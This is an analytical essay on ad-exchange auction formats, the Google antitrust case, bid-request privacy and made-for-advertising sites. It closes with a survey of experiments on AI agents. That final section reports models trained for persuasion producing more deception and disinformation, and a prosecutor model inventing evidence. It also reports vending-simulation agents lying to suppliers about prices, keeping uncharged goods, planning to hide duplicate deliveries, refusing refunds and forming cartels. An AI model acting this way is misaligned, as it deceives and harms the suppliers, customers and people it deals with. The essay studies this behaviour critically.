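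AppNexus, Index Exchange and OpenX, three large exchanges, began to switch to first-price auctions in 2017 and finished by 2018. Google's exchange, AdX, kept second-price auctions longer, partly because it had an advantage called Last Look, which let it see the best outside price before its own auction closed. In the example, a second-price exchange with Last Look could use B's $3 as a floor, so its $5 bidder would win the slot and pay just over $3.

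Google announced its switch in March 2019. Cox (2019), in *Simplifying programmatic*, said Google wanted to reduce complexity and create a fair and transparent market. AdExchanger's *Google Switches To First-Price Auction* called Google the last major exchange to change and reported that it would give up Last Look. Most of the exchange's auctions were first-price by October, and Google's 2019 release notes show that it kept 3% or less on the old format until December for comparison.

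Google did not change the format of its search ad auctions. Display advertising had originally taken the second-price format from search, according to *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (2021). No rival exchange sells the ad slots on Google's search pages, so the unchanged format there suggests that competition between exchanges drove the switch in display advertising. The comparison is rough, because a search auction usually sells several positions at once.

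### Why first-price is the only equilibrium

In *Why Do Competitive Markets Converge to First-Price Auctions?*, Paes Leme, Sivan and Teng (2020), two of whom worked at Google, modelled the choice of auction format as a game between exchanges. Each exchange has a fixed share of the slots and chooses a format. Bidders then choose one bidding strategy to use on every exchange. In the simplest version, the highest bidder always wins (so there are no price floors), the winner never pays more than its bid, and losers pay nothing. The only equilibrium, where no exchange would gain by changing its format alone, is for every exchange to run first-price auctions.

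The proof relies on the revenue equivalence theorem. If bidders' values are independent draws from the same distribution, every auction format that gives the slot to the bidder who values it most and charges losers nothing raises the same revenue on average, because bidders adjust their bids to the rules. The exchanges' total revenue is therefore fixed, and they can compete only for shares of it. For any given set of bids, a first-price auction collects the most of any such format. An exchange that runs one therefore earns at least as much as the average exchange, and more if any other exchange uses a different format. So whenever some exchanges haven't switched, at least one of them would gain by switching.

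In a simple example, two bidders compete for each ad slot, and each one's value for a slot is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Half the auctions are first-price and half are second-price, and the bidders use the same strategy in both. In equilibrium, each bids two-thirds of its value.

A bidder with a value of 0.6, for example, bids 0.4. It wins whenever its rival's value is below 0.6, which happens 60% of the time. When it wins, it pays 0.4 in a first-price auction and an average of 0.2 in a second-price auction, which gives an average of 0.3 across the two. Its average gain is 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.18. If it bids 0.3 or 0.5, its average gain falls to about 0.169.

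The higher of the two values averages 2/3 and the lower averages 1/3. A first-price exchange therefore earns 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 per slot and a second-price exchange earns 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, for an average of 1/3. Each exchange would also earn 1/3 if they all used second-price auctions, where bidders would bid their full value, or if they all used first-price auctions, where bidders would bid half their value. Total revenue is the same in all three cases, which agrees with the theorem.

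The same method works for other shares. If *s* is the share of auctions that are first-price, each bidder bids 1/(1 + *s*) of its value.

| Share of auctions that are first-price | Bid as a share of value | First-price exchange earns | Second-price exchange earns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | – | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 91% | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 67% | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
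| 90% | 53% | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.33 | – | 0.33 |

A small exchange with 10% of the auctions raises its revenue per slot from 0.33 to 0.61 by switching to first-price auctions early, because bidders barely lower their bids in response. This gain comes out of the other exchanges' revenue, which gives them a reason to follow. Once all the exchanges have switched, each earns what it did at the start. The only loss is the effort that bidders now put into working out their bids, whereas in the two-broker game both brokers ended up worse off.

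Price floors change the exchanges' revenue, but Paes Leme and colleagues proved that all exchanges still choose first-price auctions when each can pick either format and any floor. The exchanges then compete by undercutting each other's floors. With two bidders and two equal exchanges, the equilibrium floors are about 0.24 and 0.32, and average revenue is 0.3875, compared with 0.4167 if both exchanges set a floor of 0.5. Competition therefore lowers the exchanges' revenue by 7%, and more slots go to advertisers who want them.

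### Where the model may not fit

The result depends heavily on bidders using one strategy everywhere. If they adjusted their bids to each exchange's format, they would bid their full value in second-price auctions and half of it in first-price ones. Each exchange would then earn 1/3 under either format, so it would gain nothing by switching.

Paes Leme and colleagues accept that large, sophisticated buyers tailor their bids to each exchange. They argue that many smaller buyers don't, because they track their results across the whole market and may find separate strategies too expensive to develop. This is plausible for 2017, when the change was new, but less so once buying programs have data on which format each exchange uses. The model is therefore better at explaining why exchanges began to switch than why they have stayed with first-price auctions.

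The model also assumes that all bidders draw their values from the same distribution. This assumption fails when a shop recognises a returning customer and will pay far more than anyone else. The model also fixes each exchange's share of the slots and keeps every bidder in the market, but *Bid Shading by Win-Rate Estimation and Surplus Maximization* (2020) cites one selling platform's report that 10% of advertisers stopped bidding after it switched to first-price auctions.

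### What happened to prices

In theory, buyers pay the same in total under first-price and second-price auctions, but the evidence is mixed. *Bid Shading by Win-Rate Estimation and Surplus Maximization* collected estimates that first-price auctions had raised average prices by 5% to 50%. But *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) notes that some exchanges reported significant revenue losses after switching, and that some researchers saw bids fall.

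Bids can fall while prices stay the same. In the two-bidder example, a complete switch halves every bid but leaves the average price unchanged, because the winner now pays its own bid. According to all the reports, bidders needed time to adapt, so prices measured soon after a switch are probably higher than later prices.

Google tested the change before completing it. *Rolling out first price auctions to Google Ad Manager partners* (Bigler, 2019) reported a "neutral to positive" effect on publishers' total revenue and a larger share of slots won by buyers from outside Google. Google had a reason to report good results because it wanted publishers to accept the change, but the theorem also predicts a neutral effect.

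A buyer that kept bidding its full value would have paid much more. *Bid Shading by Win-Rate Estimation and Surplus Maximization* reports experiments in which prices would have roughly doubled without software to lower the bids. In the two-bidder example, the average price would also double, from 1/3 to 2/3, if both bidders kept bidding their full value after a complete switch.

### Bid shading

Bid shading means bidding less than the slot is worth. The goal is to maximise the surplus, which is the value minus the bid if the bid wins and zero if it loses. Suppose a slot is worth $5 and the software has estimated the chance of winning at four prices.

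| Bid | Chance of winning | Average surplus |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 35% | $1.05 |
| $3 | 60% | $1.20 |
| $4 | 80% | $0.80 |
| $5 | 90% | $0 |

The best of these bids is $3. Estimating the chance that a bid will win is hard because a buyer must now predict what its rivals will bid, as *An Efficient Deep Distribution Network for Bid Shading in First-Price Auctions* (2021) explains. If the exchange keeps the other bids secret, the buyer learns only whether its own bid won. Google made the estimate easier in 2019 by telling buyers, after each auction, the lowest bid that would have won.

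Some exchanges offered to shade bids for their customers during the transition. *Bid Shading in The Brave New World of First-Price Auctions* (2020) says that this kept sales going but did not get advertisers the best deal. An exchange has little reason to shade as much as it could, because it also serves publishers. Google ran one of these services. In *View the announcement archives*, it told buyers to develop their own bidding because the service would end in early 2020.

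The method in *Bid Shading by Win-Rate Estimation and Surplus Maximization* produced about 7% more surplus than bidding the price most likely to win. Combined with budget controls, it cut the cost of views, clicks and sales by 3–7%. The paper predicts that bid shading will be the next "advertising technology arms race". As in the race for speed between trading firms, much of one buyer's gain may come at its rivals' expense, and every buyer has to pay for bid-shading software.

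Most advertisers never see this work. Google told advertisers using its buying tools that they didn't need to do anything. They could still enter what an ad was worth to them, and a program would lower the bid. The auction's rules used to make it safe to bid that full amount, but now advertisers have to trust the company that shades their bids.

### Had exchanges already spoiled the second-price auction?

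A second-price auction protects bidders only if the second price is genuine, which a bidder usually can't check. If an exchange sees bids of $5 and $2 and then invents a floor of $4.90, the truthful $5 bidder pays almost its full value. That bidder would do better in an honest first-price auction, where it could bid $3 and know it would pay no more.

Truthful bidding can become unsafe even if nobody lies, because publishers can learn from an advertiser's bids how much more it would pay. Bigler (2019), in *An update on first price auctions for Google Ad Manager*, explained that publishers often noticed that their highest bids were well above the prices they received, and raised their floors. An advertiser that bid $5 every day and paid $2 might soon face a floor of $4. Bigler wrote that this practice "can erode trust" in second-price auctions.

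*Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* traces the start of the move to first-price auctions to sellers, who saw gaps of as much as 70% between the two highest bids and wanted some of that money. It also reports that people in the industry saw first-price auctions as an answer to worries about transparency, which gives some support to the view that exchanges switched to win back buyers who no longer believed the prices. However, some advertisers stopped bidding after one platform switched, so the change doesn't seem to have restored their trust, though a single platform is weak evidence.

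The two explanations are compatible. An exchange that charges each bidder more can pay publishers more, so exchanges competing for publishers would gain from high floors as well as from a change of format. If so, competition had weakened the protection before any exchange formally dropped it, and buyers lost less in the switch than the change of rules would lead one to expect.

### The US case against Google

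In April 2025 a federal judge in Virginia, Leonie Brinkema, found that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad exchanges and for the ad servers that publishers use. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, writes that the ruling described dozens of policies that disadvantaged competitors and manipulated auctions in Google's favour. These policies included Last Look and First Look, which gave Google's exchange the first chance to buy a slot.

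Google introduced Unified Pricing Rules along with first-price auctions in 2019. Publishers using Google's ad server could no longer set a higher floor for one buyer than for another. Google presented this as equal treatment, but it also removed one way for publishers to favour Google's rivals. The switch ended one unfair advantage but brought in a rule that strengthened Google's position, so it is hard to describe simply as a restoration of trust.

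Google's conduct also can't fully explain why the other exchanges switched, because they moved first and had no Last Look to give up, though it may have added to the pressure on them. PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* (2026) reports a claim by Index Exchange, which is suing Google, that a 2017 programme called Project Poirot cut bids on rival exchanges by as much as 90% while sending full bids to Google's own. Some reduction would be normal shading on any rival that had moved to first-price auctions. But if a buyer as large as Google treated exchanges so differently, the assumption that bidders use one strategy everywhere already did not hold in 2017.

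Brinkema announced the remedies in September 2026. She refused the government's request to make Google sell its exchange and ad server, and imposed six years of conduct rules with a monitor. PPC Land reports that the order bans First Look and Last Look for display ads on the open web and ends Unified Pricing Rules there. Google must also send its exchange's bids to rival ad servers in real time. According to the Department of Justice (2026), Google agreed to disclose how its auctions work, which should make hidden manipulation easier to detect. Montoya notes that the order's requirements to share data and work with rivals don't cover DV360, the buying tool used by Google's large advertisers.

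The order gives publishers back their separate floors but leaves the first-price format in place. In the two-bidder model, a small exchange that returned to second-price auctions on its own would earn about half as much per slot, so restoring truthful bidding would take a rule covering every exchange. The case for such a rule is weak, though. Competition probably removed a feature that buyers valued, but if their software shades bids well, they now pay about what they would have paid before.

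## Privacy and page quality in ad auctions

Advertisers lost little when exchanges changed their auction format, because software could adjust their bids. Visitors to a web page don't bid, but every auction uses information about them, and these auctions have reduced their privacy. The auctions have also diverted money from the pages where advertisers want to appear to pages of little value.

### What a bid request contains

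Most exchanges write their bid requests in a standard format called OpenRTB. A request can include:

- the address of the page or the name of the app
- the size and position of the slot, and the floor price
- the device's model, operating system and IP address (its number on the internet)
- an advertising ID or cookie ID, which is a code that lets companies recognise the same phone or browser elsewhere
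- the visitor's location, sometimes as exact coordinates
- the visitor's age, sex or interests, if the publisher knows them.

Any company that receives the request can read it, whether or not it wins the auction. In 2022 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which campaigns against this use of data, reported that Google allowed 4,698 companies to receive such data about people in the United States.

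In October 2026, Norway's data protection authority fined the ad exchange Xandr 92 million kroner (about €8.5 million) over data about users of Grindr, a dating app for gay, bi, trans and queer people. Xandr was previously called AppNexus and was one of the first exchanges to adopt first-price auctions. The authority found that Xandr had processed at least three facts about each person: their use of Grindr, their advertising ID and their IP address (Rijo, 2026, *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*). Using Grindr was enough to indicate sexual orientation, so even a short ad request can reveal a lot about a person. In many cases the data went through Xandr to "potentially thousands" of companies (Rijo, 2026, *Norway fines Microsoft's Xandr NOK 92m over Grindr users' sensitive data*).

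### Why an exchange that sends less earns less

Suppose a site's visitors fall into ten equal groups, and several advertisers want each group. To an advertiser, a thousand views are worth $20 if they come from visitors in the group it wants and $1 if they come from anyone else. If bid requests identify the visitors, every slot attracts several advertisers who would pay up to $20 per thousand views. If they don't, an advertiser can only bid based on the average value, which is 0.1 × $20 + 0.9 × $1 = $2.90 per thousand views.

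Identifying visitors doesn't always raise prices. If only one advertiser wanted each group, that advertiser could win the slot for little more than the $1 its strongest rival would pay. This is less than the $2.90 every advertiser would pay for an anonymous visitor. Publishers gain from the data only when several advertisers want the same person.

Header bidding makes it hard for a single exchange to withhold data. If exchange A removes the advertising ID and exchange B sends it, the same advertisers may bid $2.90 through A and close to $20 through B, so B makes the sale. A loses its fee without protecting the visitor, because B has already sent out the data. A is worse off than the careful broker in the two-broker game, whose checks still worked.

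### How large the penalty is

In 2019 Google disabled third-party cookies, the files that let ad companies follow a browser from site to site, for a random share of visitors to 500 large publishers. Revenue from those visitors fell by 52% on average. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du found the same 52% gap in revenue between US visitors who had opted out of targeted ads and similar visitors who hadn't. But Veronica Marotta, Vibhanshu Abhishek and Alessandro Acquisti estimated that a cookie raised a publisher's revenue by only about 4%.

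Both sides' evidence has weaknesses. Google earns money from targeted ads, so it had an interest in finding a large figure. The 4% estimate comes from one US media company, and people whose browsers send no cookies may differ from other visitors in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

A more basic problem is that all these studies compare some visitors who can't be tracked with many others who can. Advertisers move their budgets to the visitors they can recognise. If nobody could be tracked, advertisers would have no reason to do this, and much of the money would probably return. The large estimates are therefore a reasonable guide to what an exchange would lose if it were the only one protecting privacy, but they exaggerate what the industry would lose if all exchanges followed the same rule.

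### What regulators have done

European websites mostly use a shared system, the Transparency and Consent Framework run by the trade association IAB Europe, to ask visitors for permission to use their data. A pop-up records the visitor's choices as a string of characters, which is included in the bid request. Companies that receive the string are supposed to obey it, but they can still use the rest of the request without permission.

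In February 2022 Belgium's regulator fined IAB Europe €250,000 over the system and ordered the association to submit a plan for correcting it. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that the string is personal data and that an association like IAB Europe can share legal responsibility for it. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025) describes the Belgian court's May 2025 ruling, which annulled the regulator's decision on procedural grounds but confirmed the infringements and the fine. The court also held that IAB Europe was not responsible for what companies do with data inside the auction.

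In January 2026 the same court annulled the regulator's approval of the plan because parts of the plan went beyond IAB Europe's responsibility. The regulator must now decide again, according to IAB Europe (2026), which welcomed the ruling.

The industry had already changed the system. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), a version released in May 2023 gives visitors clearer explanations and no longer lets companies personalise ads on the basis of "legitimate interest", a legal ground that doesn't require consent. These changes improve the pop-up, but they don't reduce the number of companies that can receive a bid request.

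The Norwegian case went further because it concerned the exchange. Xandr argued that it had followed Grindr's instructions and that Grindr was responsible for obtaining consent. The authority answered that "accountability cannot be outsourced" and that Xandr had to verify the consent itself. The SEC had taken a similar view of brokers that relied on their clients' assurances about risk checks. But the Norwegian decision came almost seven years after the complaint and concerned conduct that ended in April 2020. Rijo reports that Xandr deleted records while it knew it was under investigation. Xandr could still appeal when the decision came out.

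US regulators have concentrated on companies that collect data from auctions for other purposes. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Mobilewalla, a data broker, of keeping information from bid requests even when it did not win the ad slot. The FTC said the company had gathered more than 500 million advertising IDs and precise locations linked to them between January 2018 and June 2020. An order that became final in January 2025 bars Mobilewalla from collecting or keeping auction data for any purpose except taking part in the auction. Gravy Analytics, which bought location data from other suppliers, came under a second order that restricted its sale of data about visits to sensitive places such as clinics.

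The Mobilewalla order addresses an important weakness of the auctions, that losing bidders get the data for free. But it binds only one company, and an exchange can't easily see what other companies do with the bid requests they receive.

### Limits in browsers and phones

Browser and phone makers have changed ad tracking more than regulators have. By March 2020, Apple's Safari browser blocked all third-party cookies by default. In April 2021, Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Apps without permission cannot read the phone's advertising ID. Meta told investors in early 2022 that this requirement would cost it about $10 billion that year.

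Some tracking continued after Apple introduced the prompt. Konrad Kollnig and colleagues compared 1,759 iPhone apps before and after the change and found that they contained about as many tracking tools as before. A few apps had found ways to generate a substitute for the advertising ID. Apple has since tightened some of its limits. In September 2026, its iOS 27 update blocked the web domains that The Trade Desk, a large company that buys ads for advertisers, uses to deliver ads to Safari (Rijo, 2026, *Apple's iOS 27 blocks The Trade Desk from serving ads on Safari*).

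Google, which earns far more from advertising than Apple does, announced in January 2020 that its Chrome browser would stop supporting third-party cookies within two years. It postponed the change several times and abandoned it in July 2024. A study by Zhengrong Gu, Garrett Johnson and Shunto Kobayashi found that removing the cookies cut publishers' revenue by about 29%, and that Google's proposed replacement recovered only about 4% of the loss.

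A company powerful enough to impose a common rule on everyone else can also write the rule in its own favour, and competition authorities had this concern about both companies' plans. The UK authority supervised Google's plan to end cookies because it could have strengthened Google's own advertising business, which has other sources of data. In March 2025 the French authority fined Apple €150 million over the design of its prompt, which burdened other companies more than Apple itself.

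Competition between exchanges explains well why none of them protected privacy on its own. It explains less well why bid requests included the data in the first place, because an exchange without rivals would also have earned more by identifying visitors. Xandr profited directly from sharing the data, and the Norwegian authority treated this as a major factor in setting the fine. Secrecy also contributed to the loss of privacy, since few visitors knew that an auction was taking place. The loss of privacy therefore partly supports the claim that competition removes safety margins, but deliberate profit-seeking was the other main cause.

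Competition between phone makers, on the other hand, helped restore some privacy. People choose their phones but not the exchanges that sell ad space on the pages they visit, and Apple advertises privacy as a reason to choose an iPhone.

### Pages built only to carry ads

Advertisers want their ads to appear on pages that people read with some attention, but they can easily measure only the price of an ad and whether it was visible on the screen. This created a business for "made for advertising" sites, which combine sensational headlines and thin content with as many ads as possible.

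Many of these sites pay to attract visitors. Suppose a site pays 3 cents to attract someone through a link elsewhere, then shows that person 30 ads in a slideshow. At $2 per thousand views, the ads bring in 6 cents, and the site keeps 3 cents before fees.

Buyers' programs can easily favour a page made for advertising over one that would earn the advertiser more. Suppose a news page charges $3 per thousand ads and visitors can see 60% of them, while a page made for advertising charges $2 and visitors can see 80%. A thousand visible ads then cost $5 on the news page and $2.50 on the other, so a program set to minimise that cost will choose the other page. If a thousand visible ads bring in $8 of profit before ad costs on the news page and $1 on the other, the advertiser loses $1.50 when it could have gained $3. Few advertisers can measure those sales well enough to notice.

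The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), a US trade body, was the first to measure the problem on a large scale. Its *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023) examined 35.5 billion ads that 21 advertisers bought for $123 million between September 2022 and January 2023. Sites made for advertising received 15% of the money and 21% of the ads, so an ad there cost about a third less, on average, than an ad elsewhere.

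The average campaign ran on 44,000 websites, too many to check by hand, although the study estimated that a few hundred would reach most of the intended audience. Many advertisers also could not find out where their ads had gone. Of the 67 companies that volunteered for the study, 46 dropped out because they could not overcome legal and other obstacles to getting their own data.

The investigation firm Kroll carried out 35 interviews for the study, mostly with intermediaries between advertisers and publishers. Advertising agencies often earned bonuses for saving their clients money, and one account manager said that agencies' desire to win business had "created a race to the bottom". A consultant said that if one exchange was 20% more expensive than another, he would drop it, because he could not tell what the extra money bought.

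This is some evidence that competition was a cause, but the agencies competed on price because their clients could not judge quality. An agency that avoided bad pages would have looked more expensive and had no way to prove it was better. Hidden information is therefore the better explanation, and competition made its effects worse.

### What changed when buyers could look

The ANA has since published regular benchmarks based on the detailed records of advertisers that have obtained access to them.

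| Period | Advertisers and spending | Share spent on sites made for advertising |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 – January 2023 | 21, $123 million | 15% |
| April – June 2025 | 21, $146 million | 0.8% (median) |
| July – September 2025 | 21, $142 million | 0.39% |
| January – March 2026 | 66, $160 million | 1.1% |

The two figures for 2025 come from two ANA publications from that year. The last figure comes from ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), which puts the share for all of 2025 at 0.4–0.6%.

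The samples are not strictly comparable. The 2023 study covered the open web, but by early 2026 connected television accounted for 47.5% of the spending and the web for only 42.3%. Even if all the spending on sites made for advertising was on the web, it would be about 2.6% of web spending, still a fall of more than four-fifths. A more serious problem is that the participants are volunteers who took the trouble to get their data, and advertisers that never look at theirs may still be wasting much more.

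After the first study, advertisers asked for these sites to be excluded, and agencies and exchanges began to block those on lists of known offenders. No law required this change. The timing suggests that better information was the main cause, although there is no comparison group of advertisers that lacked the information.

Advertisers still lost some of the money they took away from these sites. The share of spending that reached ads people could see, on acceptable pages and without fraud, rose from 36% in 2023 to 45.1% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Fiducia's *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026). This gain of 9 percentage points was smaller than the fall of about 14 points in the share spent on sites made for advertising. Other losses must have grown, and the largest loss of quality now comes from ads whose visibility nobody could measure.

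The ANA argued in its report for early 2026 that careful buying costs less, because the more efficient half of its participants paid $5.45 per thousand ads and the other half paid $7.40. In the next quarter the order reversed, with the efficient half paying $7.90 and the others $6.55. The efficient half still paid less in both quarters for each ad that met the benchmark's standard, but a buyer who compared only the price per thousand ads in the second quarter would again have preferred the worse ads.

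Site owners can also learn to score well on the new measures. TAG (2026), an industry body that certifies advertising companies, worked with the ANA to look for "AI slop", low-value pages that AI produces in bulk with little human input. These pages received between 1.3% and 2.4% of spending on the open web. Compared with ordinary pages, they had slightly more visible ads (77.2% against 74.9%), less fraudulent traffic and a higher cost for each ad that passed the quality checks. About 88% of the slop was also on sites made for advertising, so existing lists could catch most of it, but the other 12% would have looked to most buyers like a good place to advertise.

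### Public lists of authorised sellers

Until 2017 a seller could often falsely claim that its ad slots were on a well-known site. That year the *Financial Times* found sellers offering fake space on its website through more than a dozen exchanges. It estimated that the fake space was worth £1 million a month.

IAB Tech Lab, the technical arm of the advertising industry's trade body, responded in 2017 with a standard called ads.txt and later added sellers.json. *Before & After* (2024) explains how the two work.

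1. A publisher puts a text file, ads.txt, on its own website. Each line names an exchange and the account number of a seller that may offer the publisher's space there, and records whether the seller is the publisher's own account or a reseller.
2. An exchange publishes its own file, sellers.json, which gives the name behind each account number and identifies intermediaries.
3. When a bid request claims to come from the publisher's site, the buyer's program looks for the seller's account in the publisher's ads.txt file. If the account is missing, the program doesn't bid.

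A fraudster can still write any address it likes in a bid request, but it cannot edit a file on the *Financial Times* website.

Publishers adopted ads.txt quickly. A 2019 study by Muhammad Ahmad Bashir and colleagues found that more than 60% of the popular publishers they examined had the file. Google helped by changing its buying tools in late 2017 to reject unauthorised sellers. In one early test, the *Guardian*'s US arm and its partners bought what exchanges offered as *Guardian* video ads without checking sellers against the file, and 72% of the money went to unauthorised sellers. With the check in place, those sellers would have received nothing. The test shows that the check can stop this kind of fraud, but a single publisher's results can't show how much fraud fell across the market.

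The standard spread without a law because each participant gained by adopting it, whatever its competitors did. A publisher stopped others from selling ad space under its name, and a buyer stopped paying for fake space. The text file also cost almost nothing. By contrast, a broker that added risk checks became slower than its rivals.

The lists only work if they are accurate. Bashir and colleagues found large exchanges still buying some unauthorised space. *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (2022) found several kinds of false or unverifiable entries, such as account numbers that the exchange had no record of. Such problems were far more common on misinformation sites than on comparison sites. For example, the rate for intermediaries without a sellers.json file was 49.8% on misinformation sites and 13.3% on the others. A site that advertisers avoid can also sell through an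 account it shares with respectable sites, which makes it hard for buyers to tell whose space they are paying for.

In September 2026 IAB Tech Lab proposed further guidance, partly to close gaps in the records of who has handled each ad slot (Rijo (2026), in *IAB Tech Lab sets rules to curb duplicate ad bid requests industry-wide*). The guidance is voluntary. Voluntary adoption worked for ads.txt, where honest publishers wanted buyers to know who they were, but an intermediary that profits from a gap in the records has little reason to fill it.

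Ads.txt also doesn't show a buyer whether a page is any good. A site made for advertising can list its sellers truthfully and pass every check, which helps explain why such sites still received 15% of the money more than five years after the standard appeared.

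## Experiments in which AI agents compete

Researchers can rerun an experiment with AI agents and change one condition at a time, whereas they can't rerun the ad market of 2022 with better-informed buyers. Few researchers have yet varied the amount of competition. Most give agents a goal, such as profit or votes, and count the lies, broken rules or poor purchases that follow.

### Training a model on customers' choices

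In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media readers.

1. The model received a real product description, politician's biography or news story. It wrote two versions of a sales pitch, campaign statement or post.
2. Twenty simulated people with different personalities, all played by GPT-4o mini, read both versions and chose one.
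3. The researchers trained the model on the version that most of them preferred. In a second method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.
4. GPT-4o checked messages from before and after training for false claims and other harmful content.

The paper's summary reports 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, 4.9% more vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains come from head-to-head comparisons with the untrained model, so "6.3% more sales" means customers chose the trained model's pitch about 56.3% of the time instead of 50%.

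Two of these three pairs combine results from different experiments. The 6.3% comes from Llama trained on choices alone, and that training raised its misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The gain in votes comes from Llama, but the 22.3% comes from Qwen. The increases in false content are relative to low starting rates.

| False content | Model | Before training | Trained on choices | With text feedback |
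|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Qwen's rise from 0.91% to 1.27% is about four more misleading pitches among 1,024 test products. A firm that sent a million pitches would send about 3,600 more misleading ones, so the increase could still matter. But the training hardly improved Qwen's sales, and its pitches won only 50.5% of comparisons. Llama's social media posts became more engaging and less false. Qwen's social media results support the paper's argument most clearly, since disinformation nearly tripled and the trained model won 57.5% of comparisons.

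Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain in persuasion was not limited to the simulated customers.

El and Zou's experiment is better evidence about training for approval than about competition. Both versions of each message came from the same model, and no rival changed its own pitch in response. A monopolist that wanted to sell more could train a model in the same way. Competition may give firms a stronger reason to do so, because they lose customers to rivals with more persuasive models, but the experiment did not test this. A direct test would compare a model trained against a rival seller with one trained on customers who could only buy or walk away.

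Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a large rise in false claims by a model that had no rival. The model played the prosecutor in cases taken from trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Another model played a juror and reported, after each of three arguments, how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify anything it invented. Training rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for changing the juror's mind.

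Against a sceptical juror, the prosecutor's invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six, and nearly all cases included false information. After training against a neutral juror, the prosecutor used false information in 73% of cases. This suggests that the difficulty of winning affects how dishonest the prosecutor becomes, and a rival is only one possible source of difficulty.

Honest methods such as logical argument also helped persuade the juror, but the reward did not distinguish them from made-up claims. Some of these claims were probably not deliberate falsehoods, because the model became worse at recognising its own false claims as training went on. The ad-buying programs that favoured cheap, visible slots on worthless pages had a similar fault, since their measure of success left out what the advertiser wanted.

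### Buying agents that take the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Microsoft, describes a simulated market in which language models acted as agents for both customers and businesses. The market had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent searched for a restaurant or a building contractor, exchanged messages with the agents of several businesses, received offers and paid for one.

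The researchers scored each purchase by its value to the customer minus the price. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the average price, and any other purchase was worth nothing. Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with live music. A successful purchase is then worth $22, so paying $10 at a suitable restaurant leaves the customer $12 better off, while paying $10 at one without live music leaves the customer $10 worse off.

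When the market showed each agent the three businesses that suited its customer best, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With ordinary search, raising the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

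Every model also tended to accept the first offer it received. Bansal and colleagues estimated that this bias gave response speed an advantage of 10 to 30 times over quality. This resembles the race for speed between trading firms. A restaurant's agent that stopped to check whether the band was playing that night could lose the sale to one that replied immediately. However, the experiment measured only the buyers' bias and did not test whether sellers would drop their checks to exploit it.

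The bias should also be easier to correct than the race in share trading. A customer's agent could wait a minute, compare all the offers and choose the best, which is a small version of the batch auctions that Budish and colleagues proposed for exchanges. The customer would benefit even if no other buyer's agent waited, so this remedy doesn't need a common rule. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, and they may wait longer before choosing.

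### Vending businesses that lie to suppliers

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine for a year. The company's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the solo version, which scores each model on its final bank balance. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers by e-mail, sets prices and handles customers' complaints. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and share customers.

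Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) is the newest comparison of the solo and arena versions. It covers six solo runs for each model and four arena games between the three. Sharing customers reduced the models' average final balances by 12% to 27%. None of the three fixed prices, but all of them lied to suppliers.

The clearest lies came from solo runs, where the model had no competitors. Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the actual prices it had paid by about 0.79, then told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the reduced amounts. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a second supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

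The agents also harmed suppliers and customers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that a supplier had forgotten to charge for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate deliveries. Opus 5.5 refused refunds to customers, and Grok refused most refund requests. An earlier model, Claude Opus 5, paid only $8.54 in refunds across six arena games, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Refusing refunds is profitable in a simulation where unhappy customers have few ways to retaliate, and it would be profitable for a monopolist too.

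Price-fixing varied by model. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its arena games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. The cartels were fragile. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes an agreement to sell drinks for at least $2.15. The model that had proposed it immediately cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. The agents could complain to a "management" e-mail address, but nobody there intervened.

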